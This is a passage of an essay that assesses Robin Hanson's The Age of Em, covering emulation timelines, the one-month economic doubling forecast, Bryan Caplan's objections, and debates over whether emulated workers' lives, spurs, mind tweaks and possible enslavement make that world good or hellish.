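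### Which is likely to come first

Alexander's complaint that nobody had asked the neuroscientists now has a partial answer. After discussions with more than 50 researchers, Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly-sized brain within three to eight years. He expects the first human one by the late 2040s, costing tens of billions of dollars, with a margin of error of 20 to 50 years on the date. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, also puts a human emulation "a few decades away". Hanson's estimate of about a century no longer looks rash, though people who work on emulation are probably more hopeful about it than most neuroscientists.

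However, Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulations would be generic and lack any particular person's memories. They would not be ems, because Hanson's scenario requires copies of particular people, such as a lawyer who already knows the law. Making those copies would take longer, and Schons doesn't estimate when it would happen.

Hanson's estimate for ems has held up fairly well, but his estimate for other AI has not. Ems are now very unlikely to come first. For that to happen, AI progress would have to stall for decades while emulation, which fewer than 500 people work on directly, kept going. AI could also speed up emulation research, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that even if AI overtook humans tomorrow, a human emulation would still take about a year, because someone has to slice, stain and image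 the tissue. Ems might then arrive soon after human-level AI, with AI already doing the jobs Hanson expected ems to do.

### Two routes to a one-month doubling time

This problem affects Hanson's growth forecast less, because the forecast depends on cheap substitutes for human workers, which need not be ems. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Hanson chose a doubling time of one month for the em economy, which he reached in two ways.

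The first starts from how quickly machines could make more machines. Hanson estimates that factories and machine shops today take 1 to 3 months to produce machines equal in quantity and value to their own. *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* quotes his other example, a 3D printer that can print about half its own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long, the printer could copy itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times as long, it would need 33 days.

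A shortage of workers keeps the economy from already growing this fast. A second factory needs a second workforce, and people take decades to double their numbers. Hanson explains that once factories can also make workers, they can make everything needed for more factories.

Suppose a factory takes time *T* to produce as much value as it cost to build, after paying for materials and upkeep, and its owners reinvest a share *s* of that value in more factories and workers. Output then grows at the rate *s*/*T* and doubles every 0.69 × *T*/*s*. If *T* is three months and the owners reinvest everything, output doubles in 2.1 months. If they reinvest half, it takes 4.2 months. To double output every month while reinvesting half, factories would have to earn back their cost in about three weeks. Hanson's one-month doubling time therefore requires very high reinvestment or further innovation, and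 he does expect innovation to shorten these times a lot.

Hanson's second way of estimating growth uses history. Economic growth sped up when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. He calculates that if the next era speeds up growth by a similar factor, the economy will double every week to every month. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he says each jump multiplied the growth rate by more than fifty and took less time than the economy had previously needed to double.

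The two past jumps show that a growth rate can rise more than fiftyfold, which someone who had seen only farming societies might have ruled out. But two cases are very weak evidence about whether there will be a third jump, or how large it would be. Hanson himself calls this evidence "only a weak clue". A fiftyfold jump from today's rate would give a doubling time of 3.6 months, while a doubling time of one month would require a 180-fold jump.

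The difference between one month and a few months may sound like a detail, but it compounds.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years (today) | 1.05 times | 1.10 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 256 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 16.8 million times |

In the later interview, Hanson spoke of doubling "every few months or even faster". An economy that doubled every three months would be 16 times as large after a year, compared with 4,096 times if it doubled every month.

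He also said that a machine economy could grow a lot before it ran short of energy or raw materials, but with monthly doubling that growth would not take long. Humans use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, 8,500 times as much. If energy use rose in step with output, the em economy would need more than all of that sunlight after a little over 13 months. To keep doubling monthly for the two years that Hanson gives the em era, ems would have to get about 2,000 times as much value from each unit of energy, or find another energy source and a way to get rid of the heat.

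### Caplan's bottlenecks

Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He granted that the 3D printer argument has superficial appeal, but said that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth in practice. Zoning rules alone might be enough to slow it. Key natural resources and good locations would run short, and if ems were bad at any crucial task, everyone would have to wait for humans to do it. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. In a shorter assessment, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he wrote that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month.

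Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status* that standard growth models predict far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers, and that Caplan seems to accept this. He also pointed to the two past jumps. His reply is a good answer to the charge that the idea has no basis in economics, but it doesn't address the bottlenecks, because a simple growth model leaves out permits and shortages.

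His argument about competition between places is a better answer to the objection about zoning. Suppose one small country with 0.1% of world output lets ems build freely and doubles its output every month, while the rest of the world stands still. After ten months, it produces more than all other countries combined. Caplan expects even the friendliest governments to keep plenty of rules, but his conclusion requires those rules to cause long delays everywhere. Ems would also have strong reasons to find ways around human delays, since a day spent waiting for an official would feel like almost three years to a kilo-em.

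Physical bottlenecks are harder to get around. Ems run on computer chips, and chip factories take years to build and depend on equipment from a few specialized suppliers. A 3D printer that prints half its own parts doesn't help much if the other half includes chips. Faster workers would shorten construction, but they wouldn't make concrete set or chemical processes run any faster. If every new block of an em city needed a part whose supply took a year to double, the economy could not keep doubling faster than about once a year, however quickly everything else grew.

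This makes doubling every month look too fast, but it doesn't support Caplan's own figure. If today's growth rate doubled, the economy would double every seven and a half years, or 90 months. To keep growth below that, bottlenecks would have to slow Hanson's em economy about 90-fold, and ems would have to fail to remove them despite strong incentives to try. Even an economy that doubled once a year, far slower than Hanson predicts, would grow about fifteen times as fast as ours.

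Economists who expect other AI to come first are now discussing similar possibilities. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports that Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who leads research at Anthropic, thinks fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Korinek's argument starts from automated research, whereas Hanson's starts from automated factories. Better software can spread as fast as people can copy it, but additional physical output still has to be built.

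## Whether the lives of emulated workers would be good or hellish

Hanson doesn't consider the em world a dystopia, even though ems would earn almost nothing and work perhaps twelve hours of every subjective day. He takes the utilitarian test to be how many creatures find their lives worth living, and he thinks the em world does well by it.

Hanson's case depends on four claims: that ems have experiences, so their lives can go well or badly; that their poverty doesn't bring the miseries it brings humans; that most of them like their lives; and that a vast number of such lives is good, even if each one is modest.

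### Poverty without hunger

The claim about poverty is the easiest to accept. An em has no body to feed or fall ill, and its virtual apartment can be as luxurious as the designer likes. Hanson writes, in a passage Caplan quotes in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, that ems need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime or sudden death. He adds that most of their jobs would be at least modestly challenging, and that poverty hurts less when nearly everyone is poor. Caplan had made a similar point in 2009 in *Good News About Subsistence*, on Bet On It, where he wrote that people at subsistence could still have wonderful entertainment, art and virtual reality. These arguments show that ems could live without pain, but they don't show that employers would allow it.

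Hanson thinks ems would like their lives because of the same selection that lowers their wages. In 1994, he expected it to favor people who "value life even when life is hard". He also says that productive people tend to be happier. A workaholic who loves drafting contracts might enjoy a day that most people would hate. However, copying selects for people who accept low wages and do the job well, and they may do so for reasons other than happiness, such as a strong fear of death. Productive people today are also usually well paid and free to change jobs, so their happiness is weak evidence about ems.

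In his Overcoming Bias post *Poor Folks Do Smile*, Hanson asks why so many rich people are horrified by a vast future of poor people. An unsigned commenter agreed that it would be better if today's poor were rich, but saw no reason to wish they had never existed, because their lives are good on the whole. Another commenter thought this was the wrong comparison and that one should ask how many poor people would choose never to have been born if that made their siblings better off.

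The disagreement is partly about whether to add up welfare or average it. Suppose ten billion humans each have a welfare of 10, and a trillion ems join them with a welfare of 1 each. Total welfare rises elevenfold, but the average falls from 10 to about 1.1. Caplan understands Hanson to care about the total. Someone who cares about the average could regret the em world even if every em in it were content. Caring about the total doesn't settle the matter in Hanson's favor either. Another commenter pointed out that mines full of machines built to be happy would produce more total welfare than any number of poor descendants.

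### Slow retirement

Hanson also promises ems a comfortable retirement of indefinite length once younger minds outcompete them. They can afford it because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. In Alexander's example on Slate Star Codex, an em that costs $100 a year to run at full speed has saved $10. At 1% interest, its savings earn 10 cents a year, which pays for a thousandth of full speed. The em can live on the interest forever, but each subjective week takes about 19 years.

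The 1% interest rate comes from our own economy. If savings grew as fast as an economy that doubles every month, $10 would earn about $6.90 a month. Full speed costs $8.33 a month, so the retiree could run at 83% of full speed without spending any of the $10.

The bigger problem is that a slow retiree depends on the outside world staying stable for a very long time. Alexander expects a war to destroy the data centers after a couple of the retiree's subjective minutes. Hanson also says the instability of em civilization would limit how long slow retirees live. If the em era lasts two years, a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed experiences 17.5 hours of it.

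### Whether ending a spur is death

Few spurs would get such a retirement. At Alexander's prices, an hour of work at full speed costs about 1.1 cents, and the $10 that funds his retiree is almost 900 times that. Even if investments doubled every month, permanently retiring an hour-long spur at a thousandth of full speed would roughly double the cost of its hour of work. Competitive employers would have a strong reason to end spurs instead.

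Hanson expects ems to see the end of a short-lived copy, or spur, as a part of their own lives they choose not to remember, like a party they were too drunk to recall. Suppose an em copies herself at nine o'clock, and the spur reviews a contract and ends at ten. On Hanson's view, she has lost an hour of memories. But by ten the em and the spur are two people with different recent experiences, and the spur stops existing, whereas someone who forgets a party still wakes up the next morning.

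Hanson's comparison works if what matters in survival is that someone carries on with your memories, plans and relationships, but not if your own experience has to continue. It is also less convincing for copies that last longer. In 1994 Hanson imagined ems making copies for risky ventures, with most of these copies running out of money and facing "eviction" from their hardware. A copy evicted after five years would lose those five years of experience.

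Alexander points out that Hanson's forecast could hold even if the comparison is wrong. Some ems will accept the comparison and volunteer for short tasks, and their copies will fill the jobs. The belief would then spread among ems whether or not it was true, so its popularity would be no evidence for it.

Spurs also make it harder to say how good an em's life is. Alexander describes an em who spends every day on vacation. Each morning, her employer makes a thousand copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant vacation and starts work in a wonderful mood, yet at any moment 99.9% of these ems are working. In the morning, they would probably all say their lives were worth living, even though almost all of their combined hours are spent working.

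### Tweaked workers and the ascended economy

Alexander accepts that ems might be really happy working eighteen hours a day, and that this makes their world hard to fault on utilitarian grounds, but he doesn't think this settles whether their world is good. He says *Brave New World* also has full employment and plenty of food, and that people value other things besides material security. He would defend those values even if he holds them only because of when and where he lives. Hanson asks readers to consider the em era from its residents' point of view before rejecting it.

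Alexander also doubts that ems would stay as human as Hanson describes. Hanson allows that ems might use mind tweaks to suppress sexual desire, possibly with a switch. Alexander replies that a high dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this, and he expects ems to have such tweaks almost as soon as the em era begins. He also expects employers to use stimulants, which could act on selected brain regions without side effects on a body. His worst case is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centers. Ems who controlled their own reward centers would have little need for leisure. If their bosses had control instead, Alexander thinks the ems would be worse off than slaves and might never think, or want to think, about anything except the task.

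He sees such workers as a step toward what he calls an "ascended economy", an idea inspired by the writer Nick Land. A company that makes car batteries, for example, might replace its workers with robots and its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. An automated fund might then buy it, and its only customers might be other automated companies. If this happened to every company, the economy could keep growing without benefiting anyone.

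Alexander later withdrew part of this. In *Ascended Economy?*, on Slate Star Codex, he reasoned that every company ultimately exists to satisfy human demand, because the first companies must sell to humans, the next ones to those companies, and so on. A steel company and a mining-robot company could trade with each other forever, but nobody has a reason to set up such a loop, so it would have to form by accident. He still thought that small mismatches between what each company wants and what its suppliers do could add up across a hundred layers of companies. In Hanson's scenario the economy would not be pointless, because the human owners would still benefit, but the workers could lose everything except their work.

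Hanson had already defended breaks and wandering thoughts as aids to productivity. In the same reply, on Overcoming Bias, he adds that workers who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and that love and sex help people form them. These habits evolved because they were useful, so he expects employers to adapt them to new purposes instead of removing them. He gives Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays, as a good example. Hanson doubts that drugs to suppress Alexander's interest in sex and keep his mind on the task would make him more productive, and thinks employers in the em economy would want many copies of him more or less as he is.

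This argument is good for managers, researchers and others whose work takes years, but much weaker for a spur that exists for an hour and has no use for friendships or office politics. An employer could let the original em have a rich life and still tweak each spur to think only about its contract. Hanson assumes plenty of useful mind tweaks in his wage estimate, and a commenter under his reply noted that one slightly improved em could take over a whole industry. Hanson says he can't see thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early em era, but he offers no long-term assurances. He also doesn't say who would control an em's reward centers, which was Alexander's main worry.

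### Slavery and docility

Caplan predicts an outcome worse than overwork, in which a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argues that most people won't see ems as human, so the law won't protect them. He expects the humans who create ems to decide whose brains to copy and how to treat the copies, and to choose docile people.

Caplan then explains why these owners would use pain. The usual problem with ruling by terror is that owners don't know how much each slave can do. In his example on Econlib (2016), an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90% of the workforce. With ems, an owner could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and threaten every later copy with horrible pain for doing less.

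Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to help only with routine and physical work. Caplan objected that the research behind this claim covers workers who are free to quit. As a counterexample, he cited the Soviet nuclear program, whose scientists feared execution and quickly built a bomb. He granted that Soviet and Nazi forced laborers usually produced little, but said the camps existed mainly to crush enemies rather than to maximize output.

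The nuclear program shows that frightened people can do complex work, but not that the threat made them do it better. A bomb is also unusually easy to check, since it either explodes or doesn't. Peter McCluskey pointed out in a comment on Caplan's post that an owner can know what workers are capable of only if their tasks are fairly uniform. He added that a human who checked on ems once a day would leave them alone for years of their own time, like the crew of a ship on a long voyage centuries ago. Caplan's method would therefore work best on spurs that repeat the same task. But the threat of death would mean little to a spur that expects to end within the hour, so the owner would have to rely on pain.

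Hanson read up on the economics of slavery to see whether it supported Caplan. In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, he distinguishes full control, in which an owner uses threats of pain to dictate a slave's actions, from looser arrangements. Owners often let domestic slaves and those with complex jobs make more decisions and keep some income. Debt is looser still, because borrowers can choose their job and home as long as they make the payments. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so full control would be inefficient for them and debt would be "good enough". He found no data on docility among slaves, but in personality research passivity correlates most strongly with neuroticism, which makes workers less productive.

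In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) found several errors in this review. Hanson had written that slaves were about 10% of the US South's population. The true share ranged from at least 25% in Tennessee to as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had also called the story of sex between owners and slaves overrated, because white men fathered only 1 to 2% of slave babies. Bradley Hansen replied that this is the low end of the estimates. As many as 10% of former slaves interviewed by African Americans said their father was white. He also knew of no historian who equates indentured servitude with slavery, as Hanson had seemed to do.

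The point about credit matters most for ems. Hanson suggested that failures in credit markets might explain why Southern slaves did not become debtors instead, and he counts better credit markets among the trends that discourage slavery. Bradley Hansen answered that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves. Hanson could still be right about lending to slaves who wanted to buy their freedom, which is different from lending to slave buyers, but better credit alone would not protect ems.

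Debt may also be less of an alternative to slavery than Hanson suggests. He notes that about 0.3% of people today are slaves, mostly in debt bondage. In his wage argument, many new copies start out owing the price of their own hardware, and an em who defaults could lose the computer it runs on. Hanson answers that a poor em could run more slowly and stay free.

Hanson also argues that the first ems would be volunteers. Early scans would destroy the brain, so, as he writes in *Caplan Debate Status*, the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment as ems or die against their will. This is a good reply to Caplan's claim that the creators alone would set the terms, but it applies only to the start of the em era. Hanson expects scans of promising young children soon afterward, and they can hardly volunteer. In 1994 he also warned that pirates who stole one copy of an em might torture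 millions of copies into working as slaves. He concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill every slave job.

### What an owner could take

Hanson also argues that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. A commenter under *The Future of Slavery* explained that if ems earn only 0.1% more than they cost to run, an owner who spends that 0.1% on monitoring makes no profit.

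But Hanson estimates that wages would fall to within a factor of four of running costs. If an em costs $1 an hour to run and earns $4, an owner could keep up to $3, or 75% of the wage. Part of that $3 would have to cover training. If training costs $1 an hour, the owner would have $2 an hour left, which could pay for many guards.

Competition between owners would reduce their profits, but it wouldn't protect free ems. Suppose guards cost 50 cents an hour. An owner could then hire out an enslaved lawyer for $2.50, while a free one charges $4. The free lawyer's wage includes whatever it takes to persuade a capable em to do the job, which an owner doesn't have to pay. Slavery could therefore spread even if it made no owner rich. In this example, it stops being profitable only if coercion reduces a lawyer's output by more than 37.5%. The closer free wages are to $1, the smaller the loss of output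 that would make slavery unprofitable, so Hanson's argument is strongest in common jobs with many competing clans. Elsewhere it depends on his claim that coerced people do complex work badly. His evidence for that claim is better than Caplan's, but none of it comes from workers whose owner can copy and test them.

### Whether ems would feel anything

Caplan isn't troubled by his own forecast because he thinks ems would not be conscious. He says they would feel "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder", and he expects humans to be rich and safe. He can still claim that owners would motivate ems with pain, because an em would react to a threat whether or not it felt anything. For the same reason, an em's report that it was happy or in agony would not settle whether it felt anything.

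Caplan also accuses Hanson of only pretending to avoid the philosophy of mind. Hanson calls ems his readers' descendants and writes very little about the biological humans of the period. Caplan thinks this makes sense only if Hanson assumes that ems are conscious. Hanson replies that avoiding ordinary words for people throughout a book would be awkward, and that very little happens to humans in the em era. Caplan finds the second claim bizarre, since those humans become fabulously rich almost overnight. Hanson can forecast wages and cities without deciding whether ems are conscious, but his claim that their world does well by utilitarian standards depends on their being conscious.

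Caplan gives no argument in these posts that ems would lack consciousness. Dan Hill, a commenter, asked which part of a human mind an emulation would have to leave out to not be conscious. If Caplan is wrong about consciousness but right about slavery, owners would control a large majority of Hanson's trillions of ems through real pain.
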